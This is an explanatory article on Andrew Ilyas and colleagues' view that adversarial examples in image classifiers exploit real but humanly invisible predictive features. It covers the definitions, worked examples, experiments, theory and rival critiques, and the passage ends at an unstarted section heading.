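# Andrew Ilyas's view that model failures come from features humans do not share

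## What adversarial examples are and what Ilyas says about them

Andrew Ilyas, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that image classifiers often fail because they rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that people cannot see or would not use. He and five co-authors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed this view in 2019 to explain adversarial examples. These are inputs changed so slightly that people see no difference, yet a model misclassifies them. Ilyas has since called adversarial examples a small-scale case of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

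Ilyas studied at MIT from his undergraduate years through his doctorate. In August 2024 he defended his thesis, *From Data, to Models, and Back*, under Constantinos Daskalakis and Aleksander Mądry. That autumn he became a Stein Fellow at Stanford (Stanford Department of Statistics, 2024, *A new Stein Fellow for 2024*). By April 2026 he was at Carnegie Mellon, the affiliation he gives in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models' explanations.

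### How a classifier learns, and how to fool it

An image classifier takes in the numbers that make up an image and returns a label. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, consists of colour photographs in ten classes such as dog, cat and bird. Each photograph is 32 pixels by 32, with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. A neural network uses adjustable quantities called weights to multiply and add these numbers through many layers, producing a score for each class.

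Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), repeatedly adjusts each of a network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers its average loss on a collection of labelled images. The loss measures how wrong the network's answers are. Researchers then check the finished network on test images that were not used in training. Nothing in this procedure specifies which patterns the network should use to get the answers right.

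The same calculus can be applied to the image instead of the weights. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto in 2015 explain adversarial examples in terms of keeping the network fixed and calculating how the loss changes as each pixel changes. The fast gradient sign method, which the slides credit to the researcher Ian Goodfellow, moves every pixel up or down by the same tiny amount, in whichever direction increases the loss. In the slides' best-known illustration, a network labels a photograph "panda" with 58% confidence. After a faint, noise-like pattern is added, the network labels the image "gibbon" with 99% confidence, although it still looks like the same panda.

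### The earlier view: adversarial examples as bugs

Before 2019, most researchers treated adversarial examples as a defect of the networks, and they had two main explanations for it.

One explanation for adversarial examples is that models have so many inputs that an attacker can get a large effect by changing each one too slightly for anyone to see. A crude classifier might multiply each of its 3,072 input numbers by a weight of +1 or -1 and add up the results. Changing every number by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the total by about 0.55, because the changes mostly cancel. If every change instead matches the sign of its weight, the total moves by 30.72.

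The other explanation is overfitting. A network with millions of weights can fit chance patterns in its training sample, such as a faint tint that is more common among the sampled frogs than among frogs in general. The tint is useless on new images, but the network still responds to it, and an attacker can exploit that response.

Both explanations made the problem look fixable. The blog post that the MIT group published with its paper of the same title, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, says the prevailing view attributed adversarial examples to "quirks" that better training algorithms and larger datasets would eventually remove. On that view, robustness is a separate engineering goal that researchers can pursue without changing what makes the network accurate. They tried penalties that keep a network's weights simple, and filters that clean up the image before it reaches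 the network.

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others that different people trained separately. This transferability was awkward for the older accounts. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares a network to a hastily written program that passes its tests but has bugs wherever the tests do not reach. Two such programs would be unlikely to have the same bug, yet networks fooled by the same altered image sometimes even assign it the same wrong class. Transferability does not refute the older accounts outright, since two networks trained on the same photographs may pick up the same accidents of the sample. But high dimensionality alone explains only why every network has some weak direction, not why separately trained networks would share one.

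### The claim: the patterns are real

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues propose that the faint pattern an attacker adds to an image is often a useful signal rather than noise. They call adversarial vulnerability "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features", meaning patterns that also predict the label in images the model has not seen. Four of the six authors, Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras and Logan Engstrom, are equal first authors, so the claim belongs to the group.

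An attacker can alter a picture of a dog so that a network classifies it as a cat. On Ilyas's view, the attacker has added a pattern that really is more common in photographs of cats than of dogs, but is too faint for a person to notice. The older view was that the attacker had found a flaw in the network. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns the faint pattern along with whiskers and snouts. People think of ears and tails as the natural way to recognise an animal, but training doesn't favour them over other equally predictive patterns. This also explains transferability, because different networks trained on the same data will tend to learn the same pattern.

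In *Adversarial Examples and Data Modelling*, an August 2024 interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), Ilyas gave the starker example of a single pixel that reveals an image's class. A network could score perfectly by reading that pixel, without using features such as ears. A person would never think to look there. Changing the pixel would change the network's answer, but the picture would look the same to a person.

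The blog post tells the story from the other side. On the planet Erm live the Nets, blind except for some 32-by-32 pixel images that they gain rank by sorting into ten categories, and they have names for the patterns that help most, such as the "GAB", a sign of a "4". When they come across a human research paper in which someone adds a GAB to a "2", they cannot understand why the two images, which to them are completely different, should have the same label. (Erm is ERM, and the Nets' secret dataset, See-Far, is CIFAR.)

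The title "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" is stronger than the paper's claim. Ilyas and colleagues say in a footnote that adversarial examples may also arise in other ways, and they cite the researcher Preetum Nakkiran, who built some that exploit no predictive pattern. They do assert that standard datasets contain useful patterns humans can't see and that ordinary networks rely on them. Their most striking evidence is a network that learned from images whose labels all looked wrong. If they are right, networks would still be open to attack even if every genuine bug were removed.

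### The definitions

The paper makes "pattern" precise for a setting with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. It defines a feature as any function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a number, such as how furry an image looks. It rescales each feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, because otherwise multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful.

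A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label. Formally, it is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\right]\ \geq\ \rho .$$

The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature points to the correct class and negative when it points to the wrong one. The expectation averages the product over the data. If a feature correlates negatively with the label, flipping its sign makes it useful.

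For robustness one needs to say what an attacker may do. The perturbation set $\Delta(x)$ contains the permitted changes to the input $x$, and people choose it so that no change in it should alter the label. A useful feature is *robust* if it stays useful after the worst of these changes. Write $w_f(x,y)$ for the lowest value to which a permitted change can push the product of label and feature:

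$$w_f(x,y)\ =\ \inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}\ y\,f(x+\delta) .$$

The infimum is the attacker's move: for each input separately, the attacker picks the change $\delta$ that drags the feature furthest towards the wrong class. The feature is robust if, for some $\gamma > 0$, the average of these worst cases is still at least $\gamma$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,w_f(x,y)\,\right]\ \geq\ \gamma .$$

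A useful *non-robust* feature has usefulness clearly above zero but fails the second condition for every $\gamma \geq 0$. The feature does correlate with the label, but an attacker can reverse that correlation.

A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. The simplest loss in the paper is minus the average of $y$ times that total. A feature therefore lowers the loss in proportion to its usefulness, which is the first expectation, and standard training does not use the second expectation at all.

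### A worked example

Suppose each input has two coordinates, and both classes are equally common. Coordinate A is +1 or -1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Coordinate B is +0.01 or -0.01 and matches the label 99% of the time. An attacker may shift each coordinate by up to 0.02. A is like an ear, which is sometimes hidden or misleading, and B is like a faint texture.

Feature A already has unit variance. Its usefulness is 0.90 - 0.10 = 0.80, and the attacker can reduce that by only 0.02. Feature B has to be multiplied by 100 to reach unit variance. Its usefulness is then 0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98, but the rescaling also increases the reduction the attacker can cause from 0.02 to 2.

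| | Coordinate A | Coordinate B |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Worst-case usefulness | 0.78 | -1.02 |
| Accuracy of a classifier relying on it | 90% | 99% |
| Accuracy under attack | 90% | 0% |

The attack on B always succeeds because a shift of 0.02 is enough to turn +0.01 into -0.01. The same shift lowers A from 1 to 0.98, so its sign doesn't change.

Using both coordinates, including the robust A, does not protect the classifier from the attacker if it weights them by their usefulness, as the simple loss encourages. B then outweighs A whenever they disagree, so accuracy without an attacker is 99%. When both coordinates are right, the total favours the correct class by 0.80 + 0.98 = 1.78. The attacker can subtract 1.976 (0.016 through A and 1.96 through B), so the classifier gets even these inputs wrong and accuracy under attack is again 0%.

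Adversarial training fits the model to the worst permitted perturbation of each training input. Here any weight on B would raise the worst-case loss, so the best weight for B is zero. The resulting classifier keeps its 90% accuracy under attack, but its accuracy on ordinary inputs is nine points lower than with standard training. This is hard to reconcile with the older hope that researchers could make a network robust without changing what makes it accurate.

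Whether a feature is robust also depends on what the attacker may do. Cutting the permitted shift to 0.005 makes B robust, with a worst-case usefulness of 0.48, and raising it to 1.5 makes A non-robust, with a worst-case usefulness of -0.70. The data stay the same in both cases. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a human-centric phenomenon in this sense, because people decide which changes should not matter, and standard training contains no information about that decision.

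The definitions have a loophole, which the paper acknowledges. Suppose a third coordinate is as tiny as B but is a coin flip unrelated to the label. If it is rescaled and added to A, and the sum is rescaled to unit variance, the mixture has a usefulness of about 0.57 and a worst-case usefulness of about -0.86. It formally counts as a useful non-robust feature, even though all its predictive power comes from A and the coin flip only makes it fragile. If all non-robust features were like this, there would be no hidden predictive patterns and the claim would be empty. The group replies that its experiments rule this out, because networks trained on such mixtures would not have generalised as theirs did. The case for invisible but predictive patterns therefore rests on the experiments rather than the definitions.

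### From adversarial examples to ordinary mistakes

In the abstracts of a 2024 talk at Georgia Tech and of his thesis defence, Ilyas uses adversarial examples as a case study of how badly human intuition can predict the way models operate. In the MLST interview, he extended his explanation, that the model "learned the wrong features", to misclassified inputs in general, with no attacker involved.

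This was a remark in conversation, not a tested result, and it does not follow from the 2019 argument. In the two-coordinate example, the classifier that relies on the invisible feature makes fewer ordinary mistakes than the one that relies on the visible feature, 1% compared with 10%. "Wrong features" can explain ordinary errors only if something else happens, most obviously a change in the data. If a new camera made coordinate B random, the classifier that relied on it would drop from 99% to 50% accuracy, while the one that relied on A would stay at 90%. That sort of failure is plausible and fits the remark well. But a classifier can also get a photograph wrong because the photograph is ambiguous, because somebody labelled it incorrectly, or because the training set had too few like it. To support the wider claim, someone would have to trace a model's everyday errors to particular patterns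 that people do not use.

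## The experiments and the theory behind the claim

### Training on labels that look wrong

To show that an attacker's faint patterns carry real information about the class, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which those patterns were the only reliable guide to the label. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, and change the pixels slightly until the network assigns the image to that class.
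3. Relabel the changed image with the target class. A photograph that still looks like a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

Step 2 uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss for the target class and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds a limit. The group measured the total change by squaring the change in each colour value, adding the squares and taking the square root. For CIFAR-10 the limit was 0.5. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, a change of that size moves each value by about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect, the limit was 3.

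The group chose the target classes in two ways. In the random version, each image got a random target. In the deterministic version, each image got the class after its own on the list, so CIFAR-10 dogs were labeled "frog". The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test images.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
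| Changed images, deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet result is harder to interpret, because dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories it draws on. If the test images follow those proportions, answering "dog" every time would score 58%. But the deterministic training set gives all its dogs some other label, so a network could not have reached 64.4% by always choosing the most common label in that set. In the 2024 podcast interview, Ilyas described the experiment with cats and dogs and put the accuracy at 90%. The paper's figures are those given above, for nine or ten classes.

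In *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to critics in the online journal Distill, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain why a mere flaw could not produce these scores. Suppose the first network responded to some quantity that predicts nothing in new photographs. The attacker would change that quantity to reach the target, and the second network would learn to rely on it. The second network would then do no better than guessing on ordinary test images.

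The result has held up. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, the networks scored 55% (random) and 44% (deterministic), so years of reusing the original test images can't explain the result. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

### Why the deterministic version is the stronger test

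The random version has a higher score but is weaker evidence, as the two-coordinate example shows. Coordinate A is large and matches the label 90% of the time, coordinate B is tiny and matches it 99% of the time, and the attacker can shift each by 0.02.

With two classes, the deterministic version swaps the labels. The attacker's shift makes B match the new label in every training example. The visible feature, A, hardly changes, so it still matches the old label 90% of the time. From this data, a network could learn "B positive means class +1", which scores 99% on clean data, or "A positive means class -1", which scores 10%. A high score therefore has to come from B.

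Random targets make A unrelated to the new label at first, but the attacker then shifts A towards the new label too, which raises the average product of A and the label from 0 to 0.02. A network that learned "A positive means class +1" from this small correlation would score 90% on clean data without using B.

In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Gabriel Goh, a researcher at OpenAI, checked whether such traces exist in the real datasets. Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on only those features. It scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test images with the random-target data and 6.81% with the deterministic data, which is below the 10% expected from guessing. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but 88% is the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. Measured from the 10% baseline, leakage could therefore explain at least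 13.5 of the 53.3 points, or about a quarter. More complicated robust features might explain more.

Engstrom and colleagues accept the point and reply that they designed the deterministic version partly to deal with it. That seems right, and Goh also concludes that the deterministic result is more reliable. So its 43.7% is a better measure of the evidence than the 63.3%.

The group also directly checked which kind of feature the network had learned. The network trained on deterministic targets gave the true class for 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images. For 16.2%, it gave the next class on the list, the answer it would have learned from visible features. The group then rebuilt the training set using perturbations from an adversarially trained network, whose predictions rarely change when an image is slightly altered. A new network trained on this set gave the true class for only 5.8% of images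 and the next class for 65.5%. Without a hidden pattern pointing to the new label, it learned to match the visible features to the wrong classes.

The deterministic version also deals with the loophole in the definitions, where a robust feature mixed with a fragile coin flip formally counts as non-robust. Goh constructed features of this kind in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). If networks relied only on such mixtures, the attacker could change the coin-flip part but not the robust part. The new network would then learn either a useless signal or a useful one attached to the wrong class, and neither would bring its accuracy to 43.7%.

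In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on five sets of small medical images. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the new network scored 59.24%, against 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, a two-class set, it scored 81.62%, against 50% for guessing. These results extend the finding beyond animals and vehicles, but the targets were random, so leakage may have contributed to the scores.

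### Does the first network simply pass on what it knows?

Eric Wallace, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had a different objection. Training a second network on the wrong labels might be a roundabout form of distillation, in which one model learns to copy another. A trained network produces those labels, so they contain information about that network.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the perturbations aren't needed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 briefly, until it reached 63.1% test accuracy, had it label all 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it had labeled incorrectly. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs with their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

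In a second experiment, Wallace took a network trained on handwritten digits and had it label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels then recognised 91.04% of handwritten digits.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that their own hypothesis already describes this kind of copying. The second network must be learning the same features as the first rather than copying its weights, because the experiment also works when the two have different architectures. Those features must be useful, or the second network would fail on new images. For example, a half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A new network could learn the association from that mistake, which would help it recognize real frogs.

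The reply also cites Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), which describes adversarial examples that fool the first network but from which a new network learns nothing useful. If matching the first network's answers were enough to copy it, the new network would have learned something useful from those examples too.

Wallace's third experiment is harder to fit into this reply. Wallace gave 32 random points random labels, trained a small network on them and made adversarial examples for it. A second network trained on those examples classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. The original data had no real pattern, so the second network can only have recovered what the first had memorised. However, Wallace tested the second network on the same 32 points, whereas Ilyas and colleagues tested theirs on photographs that neither network had trained on, so memorised accidents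 would not have helped.

Wallace's results show that learning from wrong labels is not, by itself, evidence of invisible features, because the model may be learning from something visible, such as a green background. The evidence for invisible features comes from the deterministic design, in which the visible features point to the wrong class and only a tiny perturbation connects the image to its new label.

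### Removing the fragile features

If non-robust features make networks vulnerable, removing them from the training data should make an ordinary network harder to fool. To do this the group first needed a robust network, which it got from adversarial training. The method solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}\ \ell(\theta;\ x+\delta,\ y)\,\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\ell$ for its loss, and the expectation averages over the data. Training alternates between the two parts. With the weights fixed, PGD searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most on each image. The group used seven steps, each a fifth as long as the limit. Then, with the changed images fixed, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. The search has to start again after each adjustment, because the new weights have different weak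 points. Seven steps give only an approximation to the worst case.

The group then rebuilt each training image $x$ from the robust network's point of view. It started from a different training image, chosen at random, and changed the pixels over 1,000 steps to minimise

$$\left\|g(x_r)-g(x)\right\|_2 ,$$

where $x_r$ is the image under construction and $g$ gives the activations in the network's last internal layer, just before it computes the class scores. The finished image got the label of $x$. Features that the robust network ignores stay roughly as they were in the starting image, and since that image was random, they say nothing about the label. The result is a "robustified" dataset in which mainly robust features are predictive.

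As a control, the group rebuilt the images a second time using an ordinary network's activations. The table shows CIFAR-10 test accuracy without an attack and under attacks of two sizes.

| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original data | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original data | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robustified data | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
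| Standard, control data | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on robustified data raised accuracy under the smaller attack from about 4% to 48%. Because the training method did not change, the data must be part of the cause of adversarial vulnerability. The control images mostly look like their random starting images, so their labels look wrong, but a network trained on them reached 87.68% accuracy on ordinary photographs.

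Training on the robustified data still produces much less robustness than adversarial training. Under the smaller attack, the network scored 77% on the rebuilt images it had trained on, 62% on new rebuilt images and 48% on ordinary test images. The group attributes the loss partly to imperfect generalisation and partly to the difference between rebuilt and real photographs. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, the robustness almost disappeared under a stronger attack.

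On the medical images in PathMNIST, Mouton and colleagues found that adversarial training also lowered ordinary accuracy, from 88.55% to 76.08%. But when they degraded the test images with noise, blur and similar corruptions, the adversarially trained network averaged 45.78% accuracy, compared with 24.89% for the ordinary one. This is some evidence that fragile features also cause failures without an attacker, when the data change. The corruptions were artificial, though, and on PneumoniaMNIST adversarial training did not give the best result.

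### Why one attack fools many networks

The group explains transferability by proposing that networks are fooled by the same image because they use the same non-robust features. This can be tested, because if it is true, architectures that learn those features better should be easier to fool with examples made for another network.

Ilyas and colleagues made the deterministic dataset with a ResNet-50, a common image network, and trained five architectures on it. They also trained each architecture on the original data and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled it. The architectures that learned more from the deterministic dataset were fooled more often. The pattern also held when the group counted only the cases where a network predicted the exact class the attacker intended, which is harder to attribute to general fragility.

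The result is a correlation across only five architectures. Networks built much like a ResNet-50 might do well on both measures because they resemble it in other ways. Still, the older accounts gave no particular reason to expect this correlation.

### The geometry of a fragile feature

Why would data contain features that are so useful and so easy to reverse? Goh gives a simple formula for linear features. Take a feature that adds up the inputs with weights $a$ and rescales the total to unit variance. If the attacker's limit is $\epsilon$, then

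$$\text{worst-case usefulness}\ =\ \text{usefulness}\ -\ \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma} .$$

Here $\|a\|_*$ is the furthest an attacker with a limit of 1 can move the weighted total, and $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the total's standard deviation, which measures how much it normally varies in the data. For coordinate B the formula gives $0.98 - 0.02 \times 1/0.01 = -1.02$, as before. A feature is fragile when a shift that people consider small is large compared with the feature's normal variation.

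Goh looked for useful non-robust features in CIFAR-10's images of trucks and frogs. None of the data's main directions of variation was both useful and fragile by itself, but adding up many weak, fragile directions produced a useful non-robust feature. This may be part of the reason people can't see such features.

The theoretical part of the paper studies the same mismatch in a setting simple enough for proofs. The two classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds of points centred on $\mu_*$ and $-\mu_*$. They share a covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$, which describes how far the points spread in each direction. A learner estimates the centre $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ that best fit the data, then classifies a point $x$ by the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the coordinates vary independently, each is weighted by its mean divided by its variance.

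This setting has two measures of distance. The attacker's limit uses ordinary straight-line distance. The classifier in effect measures each shift relative to the spread of the data in that direction, which is called Mahalanobis distance. Theorem 1 concerns an attacker who pays a penalty, set by a constant $C$, for larger shifts. If the data have $d$ dimensions, the attack raises the ordinary learner's loss by

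$$\mathrm{tr}\left[\left(I+(C\Sigma_*-I)^{-1}\right)^2\right]-d ,$$

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and $I$ is the identity matrix. For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when the data spread equally in every direction, so that the two measures agree up to scale. With $C = 200$ and variances of 1 and 0.01, for example, the formula gives 3.01. Sharing the same total variance equally between the two coordinates reduces it to 0.04.

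Theorem 2 describes what adversarial training does in this setting. The learned mean stays at its true value, but the learned covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r\ =\ \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_*+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}I+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_*+\tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2} .$$

The number $\lambda$ depends on the attacker's limit. When the limit is close to zero, so is $1/\lambda$, and the formula gives the true covariance. As the limit grows, the identity matrix, which represents straight-line distance, has more weight in the formula. The learned geometry therefore blends the data's own geometry with the one people chose for the attacker. The group interprets this as a way to impose a preference on the features a model learns.

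Suppose the first coordinate has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.3 and variance 0.01. The second is the better guide, because its mean is three standard deviations from zero. Standard training gives the coordinates weights of $1/1 = 1$ and $0.3/0.01 = 30$. Now set $1/\lambda = 0.1$. This value is only illustrative, since in the theorem $\lambda$ follows from the attacker's limit, and the theorem covers only small limits. The learned variances become

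$$0.5+0.1+\sqrt{0.1+0.25}\ \approx\ 1.192$$

$$0.005+0.1+\sqrt{0.001+0.000025}\ \approx\ 0.137$$

The weights are then $1/1.192 \approx 0.84$ and $0.3/0.137 \approx 2.19$. Adversarial training has barely changed the weight on the first coordinate but cut the weight on the second by more than 90%.

| | Standard weights (1, 30) | Robust weights (0.84, 2.19) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 99.9% | 95.8% |
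| Accuracy if the attacker may move each point by 0.4 | 26% | 74% |
| Angle between the weights and the line joining the class centres | 71° | 52° |

Theorem 3 concerns the angle in the last row. A linear classifier's weights give the direction in which changing an input alters its score fastest. After adversarial training, that direction can lie closer to the line between the two class centres, in the worst case over possible centres. Researchers had already noticed that the same calculation on robust image networks tends to highlight parts of the picture that make sense to people, and the theorem suggests a reason.

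Robustness lowers accuracy in this example, but not in every case. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a dataset for which some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Standard training on that dataset still finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is also robust.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to photographs, which do not form two Gaussian clouds. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that with Gaussian classes, a classifier trained against an arbitrarily strong attacker can reach perfect test accuracy even when almost all the training data are in effect mislabelled. This does not happen on CIFAR-10.

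## Rival explanations and the evidence for each

### Some adversarial examples are bugs

The experiments with wrong-looking labels used adversarial examples made by PGD, the standard search. Nakkiran wrote a different search, which finds adversarial examples with no useful pattern in them. Nakkiran trained a target network $f$ on CIFAR-10, then ten more networks $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ of the same design from different random starting weights. The search changes an image $x'$ to lower

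$$L(f,x',t)\ +\ \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $t$ the attacker's class and $y$ the true one. The first term pulls the target network towards the wrong class, while the second holds the other ten to the right one. A pattern that all the networks had learned from the data would move all of them, so the search has to find something peculiar to the target.

Nakkiran then repeated the deterministic experiment, in which each changed image gets the label of the next class on the list, but allowed changes up to five times as large as in the original experiment.

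| | PGD | Nakkiran's search |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fools a newly trained network into the same class | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Network trained on the examples gives the true class | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Network trained on the examples gives the next class | 27.3% | 70.8% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's examples just matched the visible features to the wrong labels, because the perturbations had nothing to teach it.

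Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Every image is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that checked overall brightness would be almost impossible to attack. Yet after a network had trained long enough to fit the wrong labels too, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on nearly every test image. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, so overfitting must have created the weakness.

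Engstrom and colleagues defended their thesis that networks would remain vulnerable even if the bugs were fixed. They had not claimed that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them, since some architectures may not learn a pattern even when it is predictive. They added that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer between models, and that models trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary images, as one would expect if transferability comes from shared features.

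That answers the objection to the thesis as the group states it. The reply is weaker where it argues that networks trained on the deterministic data rely more on the hidden patterns than on the visible ones. They did in the group's own experiment, but when Nakkiran limited PGD to a change of 8/255 in each colour value, the new network gave the true class for 23.7% of images and the next class for 40.4%. Guessing would give the true class for 10%, so the hidden patterns were still there, but the network no longer relied on them more than on the visible ones.

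To measure how common the bugs are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. They measured how far an attack moved this average using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical, and divided the result by the typical distance between ordinary photographs of the two classes. A score of 1 means the copies' outputs change as much as if the photograph of a dog had been replaced with a real one of a cat. A score near 0 means the attack works only on the network it was made for, which makes it an adversarial bug.

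The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with successful attacks that scored below 0.10 counted as bugs. The last two columns are for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

| Largest change per colour value | Accuracy under attack | Bugs | Accuracy under attack, SAM | Bugs, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
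| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Weak attacks mostly exploit bugs, while stronger ones mostly exploit patterns the copies share. The SAM results are close to a direct test of the group's thesis. SAM removed more than half of the bugs at the two smallest attack sizes, but accuracy at 3/255 rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%.

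A second test supports the division. Crawford and colleagues had trained their networks on randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured images, which pushes a network towards features that survive such changes. When they altered adversarial images in the same ways, 95.1% of the ordinary ones kept the attacker's label, while 85.7% of the non-transferable ones, made by Nakkiran's method, went back to the true label.

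The score counts anything that identically trained networks share as a feature of the data, so it would wrongly include a flaw that they all picked up from the same training photographs. Training on the non-transferable examples gave 7.8% accuracy in the deterministic version and 11.3% in the random version. This confirms that unshared patterns are useless, but it doesn't show that all shared ones are useful.

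### Shortcuts of one training method

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accept that the patterns predict labels but doubt that this makes them real features of photographs. They compare the patterns to a backdoor. If somebody stamps a mark on every training picture of a cat, the mark predicts "cat" and a network will learn it, though it has nothing to do with cats. They reason that a real feature should help a network whatever its training task.

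To test this, they rebuilt CIFAR-10 and the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet twice, using the method behind the robustified data. In one version mainly robust features predicted the label, and in the other mainly non-robust ones. They then trained networks on each version in four ways. Supervised learning uses the labels. The other three methods are self-supervised, meaning that they do without labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one photograph.
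- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion trains it to remove added noise.

Li and colleagues then trained a simple linear classifier, with labels, on the network's outputs to measure how much the network had learned about the classes. They divided its accuracy by what the same method achieved on the original photographs, and took the lowest ratio among the four methods. For robust features this was 0.791 on CIFAR-10 and 0.672 on Tiny-ImageNet. For non-robust features it was 0.307 and 0.134, although supervised learning alone reached 0.645 with them on Tiny-ImageNet. Non-robust features taken from a contrastive network also transferred poorly to supervised learning, giving 18.71% accuracy, compared with 60.02% under contrastive learning.

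Attacks also transferred poorly between methods. A direct attack on the classifier lowered its accuracy from 78.51% to 0.78%, while an attack on the contrastive objective lowered it only to 70.31%. But a simplified version, which just pushed the network's output away from its output for the original image, lowered accuracy to 33.20%. Li and colleagues conclude that the divide between methods is not absolute.

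This is less damaging to Ilyas's view than the title suggests, because the two groups mean different things by "useful". Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the label. Training without labels does little to make a network keep a faint pattern that is only good for predicting them. In the earlier example, coordinate A is +1 or -1 and coordinate B is +0.01 or -0.01. A network trained to reconstruct both could ignore B and add only 0.0001 to its squared error, whereas ignoring A would add 1. B would still predict the class better. The backdoor comparison also fails in one respect, because nobody planted these patterns and they predict labels in new, unaltered photographs. Li and colleagues do show that the training task helps determine which patterns a network learns, and the second non-claim allows for that.

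Their other finding concerns the robustified data, on which standard training had produced a partly robust network. With a more reliable set of attacks at the original limit, Li and colleagues measured 18.93% accuracy, not far below the original 21.85%. Under contrastive learning, with a limit of 4/255 per colour value, it was 0.23%. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, at 8/255, standard training on robustified data left 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. (A change of 8/255 in every colour value is about three and a half times the original limit, measured the original way.)

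Li and colleagues take the shortfall as a sign that robust features alone may not make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues disagree. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks on their network at 8/255 were bugs, so most must have changed patterns that its copies shared. They argue that the network had gone back to non-robust features, because robust features are partly built out of fragile ones and standard training can pick out the fragile parts. If they are right, rebuilding the images is a poor way to make a network use robust features, and the experiment does not show whether such features would be enough to make it robust.

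### Too many features in too few dimensions

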